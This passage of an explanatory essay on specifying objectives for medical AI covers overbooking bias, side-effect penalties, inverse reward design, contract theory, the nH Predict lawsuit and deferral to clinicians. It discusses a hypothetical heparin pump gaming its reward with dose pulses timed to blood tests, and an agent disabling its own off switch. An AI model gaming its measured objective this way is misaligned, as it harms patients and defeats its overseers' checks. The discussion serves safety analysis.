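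| Change to the system | Remaining gap in waiting times | Efficiency lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 30% | none |
| Give every patient the same predicted risk of missing the appointment | none | 14% |
| Predict the risk without socio-economic facts | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the racial group that waits longest | not significant | 1% |
| Minimise the wait of the individuals likely to wait longest | 8% | 4% |

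Leaving sensitive facts out of the predictions worked badly because each patient's history of missed appointments carried some of the same information, as Narayanan and colleagues would expect. Changing what the software optimised worked better and cost less, although the best version needs a patient's race as an input. Shanklin and colleagues think US law is less likely to forbid using race in scheduling than in diagnosis, but they accept that some clinics will be reluctant to do it.

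Shannon Harris, one of the researchers, called the result "a rare win-win-win situation" in INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021). That seems a little generous. If total efficiency stays about the same and Black patients wait less, other patients probably wait somewhat longer. This is a loss for them, though they had no special claim to the advantage, which is a good argument for the change.

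The evidence comes from simulations and one clinic's records. Harris says in an interview for Virginia Commonwealth University's *Overbooked and Overlooked* that clinics could adopt the new objective, starting by checking their own waiting times by race, sex or income, and she expects some resistance from patients and staff. The objective is of no use until someone makes that check, because the formula protects only the groups that its designers name. Someone also has to choose the weights. *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which addresses the same problem, cites research in which modest overbooking met more of the demand for appointments but affected overtime and waiting.

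Designers can also turn a goal into a hard constraint, a limit that the system may not cross however much reward it would gain. The general form is

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where *R* is the reward, *C* is some harm and *d* is the most that the designers will accept. (E means the average over what might happen.) For a clinic where 30% of patients are Black, Shanklin and colleagues suggest allowing only schedules that give at least 20% of the good slots to Black patients and at least 60% to the others.

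That limit still allows a large gap between the groups. If the clinic has 100 patients and 50 good slots, it could give 10 of them to its 30 Black patients and 40 to the other 70. A third of the Black patients would get a good slot, compared with 57% of the others. The limit also doesn't reward the software for narrowing the gap further, whereas the race-aware objective rewards a smaller gap until there is none.

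Constraints suit the heparin pump well. A rule that the flow may change by no more than 10% an hour makes the pulse trick impossible, and a maximum dose rules out the worst kinds of exploration. (Researchers can also avoid unsafe exploration by learning offline, from stored records, as *Development and Validation of Heparin Dosing Policies Using an Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2024) does. No patient then receives an experimental dose, but the records can't fully show what the new policy would do.)

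Writing constraints is difficult because somebody has to think of each rule and its exceptions. Patients who start on heparin often need a large first dose, which the 10% rule would forbid. The designers could exempt the first hour, but the rule would still block a large dose on the third day for a patient who needs one because the infusion was stopped for surgery. Economists call a contract with gaps like these incomplete. Ethical rules, such as a ban on deceiving patients, can also be written as constraints, but they raise the same problem with exceptions.

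Adding another objective can make an old problem worse. Challen and colleagues worry that a learning pump might demand inconveniently frequent and expensive blood tests. A penalty for each test would discourage this, but it would also leave more hours when nobody measures the patient's blood, so the pump would need fewer pulses to get a perfect score.

### Penalties for harm that nobody listed

A side-effect penalty is an attempt to avoid the long list. Instead of naming each forbidden harm, designers subtract something for any large change to the world that the task didn't require. Victoria Krakovna and her co-authors at DeepMind, an AI company, explain the idea with a vase and an omelette. A robot crossing a room should go round a vase, because breaking it saves only a moment. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, and a flat ban on irreversible actions would stop it. Krakovna, Orseau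 and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore use a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh:

reward for the task − β × (distance from a baseline)

The baseline is the state of the world that the designers compare with, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Their measure of distance, relative reachability, asks how much harder it has become to get to other states. Write B(s) for how easily the system could reach a state *s* from the baseline, on a scale from 0 to 1, and A(s) for how easily it could reach *s* now. With *n* possible states, the distance is

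d = (1/n) Σ max(B(s) − A(s), 0)

Suppose three states matter for the ventilator that protects today's oxygen level but damages the lungs: the patient breathes unaided, needs low pressure or needs high pressure. If the ventilator keeps its present settings, the reachabilities of these states are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. If it raises the pressure, they become 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0. The first state loses 0.3, and the formula excludes the third state's gain, so the distance is 0.3 / 3 = 0.1. With β = 1, the ventilator will raise the pressure only if the better oxygen level is worth more than 0.1. This method needs no rule about lung damage, but someone has to include breathing unaided among the states.

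Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a broader measure called attainable utility preservation. Designers give the system a set of extra goals, and the penalty measures how much an action changes the system's ability to achieve each of them:

reward for the task − (λ / scale) × Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

Qᵢ is the most the system could still achieve on extra goal *i* after acting, or after doing nothing for one step. The scale keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the extra goals, and λ has the same role as β. The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues include gains because a machine that disables its own off switch becomes more able to achieve almost anything, and a penalty on losses alone would allow this.

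The most surprising result is that the extra goals can be random. In simple computer games where an agent moves around a small grid, five random goals were enough to make the agent cautious. This is probably because losing one ability tends to mean losing others, so an agent that jams a crate into a corner gets worse at many unrelated tasks. But when λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task.

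The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure of distance. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in grid worlds and found that two of them created bad incentives. The hospital versions below are hypothetical.

| Baseline | What went wrong in the grid worlds | A hospital version |
|---|---|---|
| The world when the system started | The agent took a dish off a restaurant's conveyor belt to stop a customer eating it | The system scores better if a surgeon's irreversible operation doesn't happen |
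| The world if the system had never acted | The agent saved a vase, collected the reward and put the vase back where it would break | After saving a patient, the system scores better if the patient dies after all |
| The world if the system did nothing in the latest step | Neither of these, but the comparison needs a forecast to catch delayed effects | An overdose looks harmless until the bleeding starts hours later |

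The third baseline, called stepwise inaction, did best with both measures. These worlds are tiny, and the agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues present the results as a proof of concept and say the exact version of their measure is too slow to compute for anything more complex.

The penalties have mixed results when applied to the heparin pump. Heparin wears off within hours, so until a clot forms, the pump can undo most of a pulse's effects. A penalty that counts only irreversible changes would therefore be close to zero. Attainable utility preservation would penalise the pulses, because each one changes what the pump can achieve over the next few hours. It would also penalise a large dose for a patient who urgently needs one. Only the reward term distinguishes the pulses from the urgent dose, and it favours the pulses.

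This may be an unfair test, because these penalties aren't meant to prevent reward hacking. Challen and colleagues also describe a true side effect, in which the pump keeps the patient in range by managing the infusion in a way that delays other medicines. A penalty could discourage this if the pump's model of the world included the other medicines. If the model contains only the aPTT, the dose and the patient's weight, it represents a patient whose antibiotic is three hours late in the same way as one who got it on time, and no extra goal, random or otherwise, can depend on the difference.

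### When doing nothing is dangerous

The penalties treat doing nothing as harmless. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this with the example of a car on a winding road. The car will crash if the driver does nothing, so a self-driving system would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway.

Very sick patients are in the same position as the car. Suppose a patient with sepsis will almost certainly die without treatment, and a system must choose between two drugs. Both save the patient's life, but the first destroys the kidneys. To keep the sums simple, suppose each choice affects all the patient's possible futures equally.

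| | Reachability of each future | Penalty for losses only | Penalty for any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment (the baseline) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Drug that destroys the kidneys | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Drug that spares the kidneys | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 |

Relative reachability doesn't help choose between the drugs, because both leave the patient better off than no treatment would. A penalty on any change is counterproductive here, because it is largest for the drug that works best. Designers could make the reward for recovery large enough to outweigh the penalty, but they would then be relying on the reward to protect the kidneys, even though the penalty was supposed to cover what the reward left out.

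A better baseline would be ordinary good care. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" for the car, but they warn that such a baseline is hard to define for every task at once. Defining one is easier for a narrow hospital system, which has only one task. Many hospitals already give heparin by a protocol based on body weight, so designers could penalise departures from that protocol instead of from doing nothing. The system would then incur a large penalty for giving pulses before each test and none for a normal first dose.

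A system penalised for departing from the protocol also inherits the protocol's errors. If the usual dose is too high for patients with failing kidneys, the penalty discourages the pump from correcting it. Designers would have to decide how much to trust the reward and how much to trust existing practice, and set the strength of the penalty accordingly.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a method that adjusts the strength, λ, during use as results come in, with a mathematical guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Designers would not have to guess λ, but somebody must first define an undesirable outcome and notice when one occurs. On a ward, some of the results used to make the system more careful could be cases of patients bleeding, and a long-run guarantee doesn't protect the first patients harmed.

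### Treating the objective as evidence

The remedies so far all add something to the formula, whereas inverse reward design changes how the system interprets it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) observe in *Inverse Reward Design* that designers write an objective with particular situations in mind. In their example, an engineer builds a robot to cross grass and dirt, and tells it to reach its target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. The robot then comes to a field of lava. The written objective does not penalise crossing lava, so a robot that follows it literally drives in.

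The engineer never tested the robot near lava, so her objective is poor evidence of what she wants there. An objective that forbade lava would have produced the same behaviour on grass and dirt. The robot should therefore treat both objectives as possible and avoid the lava until it has more information.

To make this precise, let *v* be the objective that the designers wrote and *w* a candidate for the one they intended. Let U(w, v) be how well the behaviour that *v* produces in the training environment scores on *w*. In simplified notation, the probability of each candidate is

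P(w given v) ∝ P(w) × exp(β U(w, v)) / Σᵤ exp(β U(w, u))

P(w) is the probability of the candidate before anyone sees the written objective. The sum covers every objective *u* that the designers could have written, and β now stands for how good they are at writing objectives. A candidate becomes more likely if the written objective serves it better in training than the alternatives would.

This can defeat the pulse trick. Suppose the designers wrote "share of tests in range", and the only other candidate is "share of hours in range". They trained the policy on a pump that could change its flow only after a test, like the one in the 2016 study. On that pump, either objective leads to a steady flow, so the written objective is no evidence for one candidate over the other. If the two started out equally likely, each still has a probability of 50%.

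The hospital then buys a pump that can change its flow at any time. In the table above, the steady flow scores 0.75 on both candidates, while the pulses score 1.0 on tests and 0.25 on hours. A cautious system that judges each policy by its worst score among the plausible candidates will choose the steady flow. Its designers had to include "hours in range" among the candidates, but they didn't have to foresee the pulses.

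The result reverses if the training pump could already give pulses. The written objective then produces pulses in training, which score 1.0 on tests and only 0.25 on hours. With β = 10, the formula gives a probability of about 99% that the designers wanted tests in range. The method assumes that the written objective led to good behaviour in training, so the pulses count as evidence of what the designers want. Krakovna and colleagues note that inverse reward design helps in new situations but can't correct an objective that was already wrong in the old ones. This limit applies to the cost program and the Transplant Benefit Score, whose objectives were wrong from the start.

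Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method in grid worlds with lava, and it steered the robot away even when the designer had given the robot no lava detector. They considered only objectives that are weighted sums of features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, notes that the candidate objectives don't have to be ones the designers could have written themselves. This widens the list considerably, but each candidate still needs a starting probability, and a harm that appears in none of the candidates has no effect on what the system does.

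Caution is also easier for the robot than for the pump, because the robot can walk round the lava. If a patient is bleeding from the stomach and has a clot in the lung, it is dangerous to raise the heparin dose, lower it or leave it unchanged. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that an uncertain robot could ask for help. For the pump, that means an alarm at the bedside and a nurse or doctor who knows why this patient is on heparin.

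## What should fill the gaps that a written objective leaves?

The nurse who answers the pump's alarm also knows what nurses are supposed to do, although nobody wrote most of it down for her. Suppose her instructions are to phone people on the readmission list, ask them six questions and record the answers. If one of them is so breathless that he can hardly speak, she stops asking the questions and calls him an ambulance. She would be at fault if she kept to the form, even though it was all she had been told to do.

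Some researchers think that duties like this, which come with a role, could also fill the gaps in a machine's objective. The idea is attractive because nobody would have to list every harm in advance. But somebody still has to define the role, and the people a system affects may disagree with the people who run it about what that role is.

### The box carrier and the vase

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare an objective to an employment contract. In theory, an employer could write a complete contingent contract, which sets the worker's reward for every action in every situation so that the worker always gains most by doing what the employer wants. In practice nobody can write one, because people fail to foresee some situations, drafting terms for all of them can be too expensive, and courts can't enforce terms about things they can't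 verify. For example, a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

Designers leave gaps in objectives for much the same reasons that people leave gaps in contracts. The liver score's five-year limit is rather like a term left out because no court could verify it. Other gaps in contracts are deliberate, because the parties expect to renegotiate or prefer to leave a question to a judge who will know more when it comes up. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

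Their main example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the list of accidents that Challen and colleagues adapted for medicine. A robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. It trained in an empty room, but now somebody has put a vase of water in its path. The reward depends only on boxes, so the robot knocks the vase over. A person hired on the same terms, so much per box and nothing about vases, walks round it. The explanation has four steps:

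1. Her written terms are only part of her contract. Courts and custom add implied terms, one of which is that she shouldn't break things on the way.
2. Ignoring an implied term costs her something. Her employer may charge her for the vase or dismiss her, other employers may hear about it, and she may feel ashamed.
3. She and her employer both know this when they make the agreement, so he can hire her on a contract full of gaps.
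4. The robot has only the written part. To do as well as she does, it needs some way to consult the same outside rules.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a robot would have to work out how the people around it would judge a particular action at the time, because they think giving it a full list of norms is as impossible as writing a complete contract. For example, nobody will care if a robot breaks a vase while carrying boxes of equipment for trauma patients, unless the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. The paper offers this approach as a conjecture and a research programme.

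### Why a score is not an employee

The penalties in the second step all fall on somebody with money, a reputation or a conscience, and a readmission score has none of these. Its designers could subtract points for a broken vase, but only if they foresaw the vase. The box carrier's employer doesn't have to foresee it, because he can decide afterwards that she was careless. She knows this, so she takes care beforehand.

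Punishment can still influence the people who build and use the score. If a court makes the hospital or the software company pay for a death, they have a reason to look for the next gap before someone else dies. This is the same mechanism as in the vase story, but the company's engineers do the anticipating, and the punishment does not make the score any more aware of its role.

A narrow system may also be unable to represent the norm. Most nurses would agree that nobody should send a frail man home in January to a flat without heating. A hospital could write that into its software as a constraint, but it would have no effect because the score has no column for heating. To apply a norm, a system needs the rule and a way to recognise cases that fall under it, and a narrow system gets both from its designers. The proposal to consult outside rules therefore suits software that can take in a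 description of a new situation, which a score with fixed columns can't do.

The comparison is imperfect because much of contract theory deals with workers who would rather do something else, while a system that maximises a score has no interests of its own. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that a machine and its designer share a goal in principle. But once the written reward differs from the intended one, maximising the written reward can hurt the designer just as a dishonest worker would, as happened with the heparin pulses.

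One lesson from the economics applies even to a system that can't be punished and has no understanding. When part of a job is easy to measure and another part is hard, strongly rewarding the easy part damages the hard one. A school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test practice and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Hospitals can easily measure the length of a stay, but not a patient's readiness to go home. If designers can't measure readiness, weakening the reward for short stays may work better than keeping it strong and hoping that staff will compensate.

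### Criteria for a triage score

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reach a similar position from philosophy in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that AI systems should meet the "normative standards appropriate to their social roles", rather than satisfy people's preferences, individual or combined, as AI research commonly assumes. For a general-purpose assistant, that standard is the ideal of a good assistant. A narrow system needs criteria specific to its task, context or role, and everyone with a stake in the system should help agree on them.

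Suppose an emergency department has one free doctor and seven waiting patients. One may be having a heart attack and needs an hour, and the other six have cuts that take ten minutes each. All seven want to wait as little as possible. If the doctor treats the cuts first, the patients wait a total of 210 minutes. If she starts with the possible heart attack, they wait 510. A system that minimises total waiting time would therefore leave the possible heart attack until last.

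A defender of preferences would reply that the heart patient's preference is much stronger and should count for more. That is reasonable, and in this example a weight of more than six per minute reverses the order. But no hospital finds this weight by asking people in the waiting room how much they mind waiting. It comes from the norm that triage goes by urgency, which was there before anyone added up preferences. (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow that learning a reward from preferences can work for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another. Overtime against idle time in a clinic's timetable may be such a case.)

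The criteria also depend on which decision the output is used for. Many scores predict whether a patient will be admitted to hospital. An 85-year-old who lives alone and has broken her wrist may well be admitted, but she can safely wait an hour. A 25-year-old with a severe allergic reaction needs treatment immediately, even though he may be home by the evening. A score that ranks her above him helps a manager plan tomorrow's beds, but it is dangerous if the nurse at the front desk uses it to decide who is seen first. The hospital could introduce that second use without retraining the model, just by showing the score on the nurse's screen.

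For the front desk, a hospital might settle on criteria like these:

| Criterion | How the hospital could check it |
|---|---|
| More urgent patients go first | Compare the ranking with what doctors found, rather than with who was admitted |
| Missing information never moves a patient down | Delete entries from old records and run the score again |
| Equally urgent patients wait equally long | Compare waiting times by age, race, language and insurance |
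| A nurse can move a patient up without permission | Count how often nurses do it, and ask those who never do |

Each criterion is pass-or-fail, so the hospital doesn't have to combine them into a single number. They can still conflict. For example, a score that counts every blank entry as a danger sign would meet the second criterion, but on a busy night it would put people with no records ahead of people who are clearly ill.

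Many people have a stake, including patients, nurses and the ambulance crews who can't leave until somebody takes over their patient. A manager whose hospital has a four-hour target may want the person who has waited three hours and fifty minutes to go next, whatever is wrong with him. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer seeking agreement to averaging everyone's wishes. One way to seek it is to ask which rule people would accept before they knew whether they would arrive with a cut or a heart attack. The manager's rule does badly on that test. But the test doesn't settle how much weight to give a blank entry, and somebody still has to decide whom to include in the discussion. People who never reach the hospital because they have no transport are unlikely to be included.

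### Whose goals?

Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two kinds of alignment that the word "role" tends to blur. A system is directly aligned if it does what its operator wants. Social alignment concerns its effects on everyone else, including people who are harmed and have no say. The operator needs better engineering to fix a failure of direct alignment, but may be satisfied with a system that fails socially, so somebody else has to set rules.

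This distinction separates two systems from earlier sections. The cost program failed the hospitals that used it, while the overbooking software did what clinics had asked, to the detriment of Black patients.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to institutions. A system that is entirely faithful to the organisation running it can still do harm if the organisation's goals are poor, so the paper calls for aligning AI systems and institutions together.

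One remedy contract theorists propose is to sell the firm to the worker, who then gains from everything that is good for the business. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest a machine version, in which software that labels photographs for a social network would also earn rewards for advertising revenue and lose them for bad publicity. An insurer could reward a system that helps manage claims in the same way. The system would learn to avoid refusals that end up in the newspapers, but its rewards would not discourage refusals that nobody contests.

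### The nH Predict lawsuit

Many older Americans get their Medicare benefits through private insurance plans called Medicare Advantage plans. UnitedHealth Group, the largest provider of these plans, owns naviHealth, which manages members' care after they leave hospital. naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a HEALTH CARE un-covered newsletter post by a critic of the insurers, the program compares each new patient with about six million earlier ones.

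In May 2022 Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, went into hospital with a fractured leg and ankle. According to the post, his family claims that the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, until the algorithm determined that he was done. They say they then paid for his care themselves for nearly a year, until he died. His estate and other patients or their families have been suing UnitedHealth Group since November 2023. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company admits the hospital stay, the recorded fractures and the end of coverage, and denies or declines to confirm most of the rest.

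| | Plaintiffs allege | UnitedHealth replies | Courts so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who refuses coverage? | nH Predict, in place of doctors | Only physicians, who don't rely on it | Undecided |
| How accurate is it? | The company knew it was inaccurate, since over 90% of appealed denials are reversed | Denied | Undecided |
| Must staff follow it? | A 2023 target tied stays to within 1% of the prediction | Care coordinators use their clinical judgement | The company must disclose how it evaluates and pays them |
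| Why does the company use it? | Profit | To plan care and safe discharge | The company must disclose the savings it projected when it bought naviHealth |

The figure in the second row covers only refusals that were appealed, so it isn't the "90% error rate" that posts on social media have made it. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would mean 200 appeals and about 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800. People who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't, or just more help at home. Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs also claim the company approves any appeal that reaches a late stage, so that nobody can exhaust the process and go to court. If that is true, some of the reversals are legal tactics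 and are weak evidence that the refusal was wrong. HEALTH CARE un-covered adds that federal investigators found a reversal rate of 97% for naviHealth and about 95% for appealed refusals of skilled nursing care in general, so the high rate is hardly peculiar to companies that use nH Predict.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning aid that estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility, how much function they will regain and what help they will need at home. By the company's account, about 2,000 care coordinators, apparently mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but can't refuse it. They pass doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient.

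However, the memorandum also states that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the date for reviewing whether a stay is still necessary. They have the final say on the date, and federal rules require periodic assessments anyway. Still, an insurer can end coverage only when somebody reviews the case. Suppose two patients are recovering at the same speed, and the program predicts 14 days for one and 25 for the other. If the reviews follow the predictions, the first patient has to show that he still needs care about 11 days earlier than the second. A physician who has never seen the program's output could then refuse him coverage in good faith, and the program would still have influenced the outcome.

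Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to get one's decision carried out. Both sides of the dispute seem to agree that the physicians have formal authority, but they disagree about whether the physicians have real authority. The alleged 1% target matters here because 1% of a 20-day stay is less than five hours, though the target would be less strict as an average over many patients. It would also be a textbook case of rewarding what is easy to measure, and it would make the predictions look more accurate by making patients leave on the predicted day.

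The company's public statements also mix forecast with advice. It told The Minnesota Star Tribune, in *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025), that staff use the tool to "suggest the care and services they should be receiving". The average length of stay for similar patients describes past practice. It shows what this patient should receive only if past practice was right and he is like the others in the ways that matter.

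### What the court will and won't decide

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim let two claims go forward, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing. The covenant is the kind of unwritten term that the box carrier's contract contains. He dismissed four other claims, including insurance bad faith and unjust enrichment, according to Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealthcare AI Lawsuit Can Proceed, Federal Judge Rules* (2025). Federal Medicare law overrides most of the plaintiffs' arguments.

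In June 2025 the judge confined both remaining claims to breaches of the insurance documents' terms. The court will ask whether the company kept its promise in those documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. Either side could therefore win without the court deciding whether Lokken needed more care.

The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) requires the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted from it and whether they meant it to replace doctors' judgement. The company doesn't have to hand over the source code, the data or the medical guidelines behind the program, because the magistrate judge, Shannon Elkins, wasn't persuaded that they were relevant to the contract. She has a point, since the plaintiffs and the company could be describing exactly the same code. The difference between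 the programs they describe lies in training manuals, review dates and staff appraisals.

The same order mentions a Senate investigation that found the company's refusals of this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Elkins cited the investigation to explain why older documents were relevant, so the citation isn't a finding against the company. The increase also can't separate the software's effect from that of naviHealth's reviewers, because the insurer began using both on the same day.

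By early October 2026 no court had ruled on what nH Predict does. Georgetown Law's list of filings, which runs to 18 September, shows no decision on the merits or on whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of everyone in their position. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave them until 31 December to ask for permission to do so and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. These dates may slip, because at a hearing on 1 September she let the company add a new defence, moved a deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and told both sides to propose new dates for the rest (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

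In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the alignment failure is direct if UnitedHealth wants accurate discharge plans and the program misjudges patients. Better predictions would help in that case. If UnitedHealth wants shorter stays, as the plaintiffs believe, the program may be serving it very well while families pay for the remaining care. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that families paid about $220,000 in the named cases alone. More accurate forecasts would not help them. The remedy would have to change staff targets, the rules for refusing care or the way Medicare pays insurers. *Full-Stack Alignment* is concerned with changes at this level.

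### When the role itself is at fault

The company has a serious answer to the charge that it puts savings first. It points out in its memorandum that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to reduce spending, and that the government expects insurers to cut care that isn't medically necessary. On this view, holding down costs is part of the insurer's publicly assigned role. An unnecessary week in a nursing facility also costs taxpayers money. So "follow the norms of the role" doesn't settle the case, because the patient, the insurer and Congress would each define the role differently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have them negotiate. Lokken did have a contract, but the insurer wrote it and he could only accept or reject it.

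Professional norms are a better source than the operator's wishes, because they come partly from outside the institution. A hospital can't release a nurse from her duty to the breathless man on the phone. But professions can be wrong for a long time. In the early 1960s most American doctors preferred not to tell patients they had cancer, and by the end of the 1970s nearly all preferred to tell them. Software that followed medical custom in 1961 would have hidden the diagnosis. Likewise, a sepsis system built to follow the usual hierarchy at Duke would have warned fewer doctors.

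People in a role can also resist it. A clerk can bend the cancellation rule for a patient who has come a long way, and a coordinator who thinks a review date is too early can move it if her manager lets her. Software applies the institution's rule the same way in every case. That protects patients from favouritism, but it also removes the small exceptions that limit the harm a bad rule does.

Contract lawyers would suggest planned renegotiation. A hospital could have its triage criteria lapse after two years unless the people who agreed on them meet and renew them. A promise to revise the criteria would be weaker, as the long-delayed changes to the liver scheme show. With an expiry date, those who want to keep the criteria would have to get them renewed, but the hospital would need another way to prioritise patients if they lapsed.

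## Can a system take in its context at the time of use?

A hospital that updates its triage criteria every two years still cannot write into an objective beforehand which nurses will call in sick on a given morning. Somebody must tell the system that day, or the system must detect the absences itself. Either way, the information is run-time context. The readmission software that reads the staff roster and shortens its call list is a modest example. In the most ambitious proposals, a general-purpose model reads the hospital's policies and the patient's notes, then decides what to do with the score.

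### When to give no answer

The simplest way for a system to use context at run time is to recognise cases it should not decide. A program that reads scans might estimate a 2% chance of cancer for one woman and 45% for another. With confidence thresholds, it could answer only when the chance is below 5% or above 90%, and leave the other cases to a doctor.

This does not help with patients unlike anyone in the training data, because a model can be confident and wrong about them. COMPOSER, a sepsis model developed at the University of California San Diego, has a separate check for such cases. In *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) designed the check to detect records that look unfamiliar because of errors, missing entries or a change in the patients. COMPOSER labels these records "indeterminate" and gives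 no prediction. The check uses conformal prediction, which sets a boundary around the cases the model has learned from. As a simplified example, if 95% of past records have a strangeness score below 3 and a new patient's is 8, the patient is outside the boundary.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports on two emergency departments that began using COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction model, in December 2022. Nurses got an average of 1.65 alerts each per month and closed only 5.9% of alerts without a response. Over the next five months, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. A statistical model predicted 11.4% without COMPOSER, so the researchers estimate that 22 more patients survived.

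But the death rate before the launch was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated improvement is a rise in deaths that the statistical model predicted but that didn't happen. The fall was significant at only one of the two hospitals, and patients weren't randomised. The study also can't separate the effect of the "indeterminate" label from the effect of alerting nurses at all, although Boussina and colleagues cite an earlier result that the label cut false alarms by 75%.

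### When to hand the case to a person

In an emergency department, somebody is already looking after the patient when the software gives no answer. Elsewhere, the system has to hand the case to a person, which is called deferral. Systems can learn which cases to defer from past examples of their own mistakes and people's. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, give the standard objective, which is to minimise

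E[ g(x) · 1[m(x) ≠ y] + (1 − g(x)) · 1[h(x) ≠ y] ]

Here *x* is a case, *y* is the right answer, m(x) is the model's answer, h(x) is the person's answer, and g(x) is the chance that the model handles the case. Each square bracket is 1 if the answer inside it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The average is lowest when every case goes to whichever of the two is less likely to get it wrong.

A hypothetical screening service has 800 clear scans and 200 unclear ones. The model misreads 1% of the clear scans and 30% of the unclear ones, and radiologists misread 2% and 10% respectively.

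| Who reads the scans | Errors on clear scans | Errors on unclear scans | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads everything | 8 | 60 | 68 |
| Radiologists read everything | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| The model defers all 200 unclear scans | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| The same, but only one radiologist is on duty | 8 | 60 | 68 |
| The model defers 100 unclear scans to that radiologist | 8 | 40 | 48 |

Deferral gives better results than either the model or the radiologists until staff are short. In the fourth row, the lone radiologist reads the first 100 unclear scans as well as usual, but is so tired by the second 100 that half of the answers are wrong. These errors cancel all the benefit of deferral. Results would be better if the system stopped deferring after 100 scans, even though the model is bad at reading the remaining unclear ones.

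Zhang and colleagues cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 is typical. Their system counts how many cases a person has already handled and defers to that person less as fatigue sets in. It was more accurate than four older methods on four sets of images, including slides of colon tissue. But the tired experts in these tests were simulated, with error rates that followed curves the researchers had chosen. Another drawback is that hard cases arriving late in a shift go to the machine. A hospital might prefer to call in a second radiologist, but the system doesn't have that option.

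Overload also makes people wait. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, include the queue in the rule. Their system defers a case when

c × (1 − h) > M(b)

Here *h* is the model's accuracy at its current level of confidence, *c* is the cost of a wrong answer, and M(b) is the cost of sending one more case to experts who already have *b* waiting, including the delay to other cases. Suppose *h* is 80% and *c* is 100, so that answering costs 20 on average. A review costs 4, each waiting case costs 1 per hour, and the experts have an even chance of finishing one case in any hour. If no more cases arrive, M(b) is 5 + 2*b*. The system will defer when seven cases are waiting, because deferring costs 19, but will answer by itself when eight are waiting, because deferring would cost 21.

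The same patient would therefore see a doctor on a quiet night and get the model's answer on a busy one. Busy hospitals already ration attention, but a nurse deciding who to see first can notice which patients in the waiting room are getting worse.

The system finds out whether it was right only when an expert reviews the case. If early luck makes it overconfident about some kind of case, it will stop deferring those cases and never discover the mistake, much like the hospital that stopped giving ECMO and so had no evidence that ECMO had improved. Saketos and colleagues have the system assume the lowest accuracy that the evidence reasonably allows, so it keeps deferring until it has enough reviews. They tested this on mathematics problems and medical exam questions, with experts who never make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues' experts get tired but never have a backlog, while real radiologists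 face both problems at once.

### A test in German breast screening

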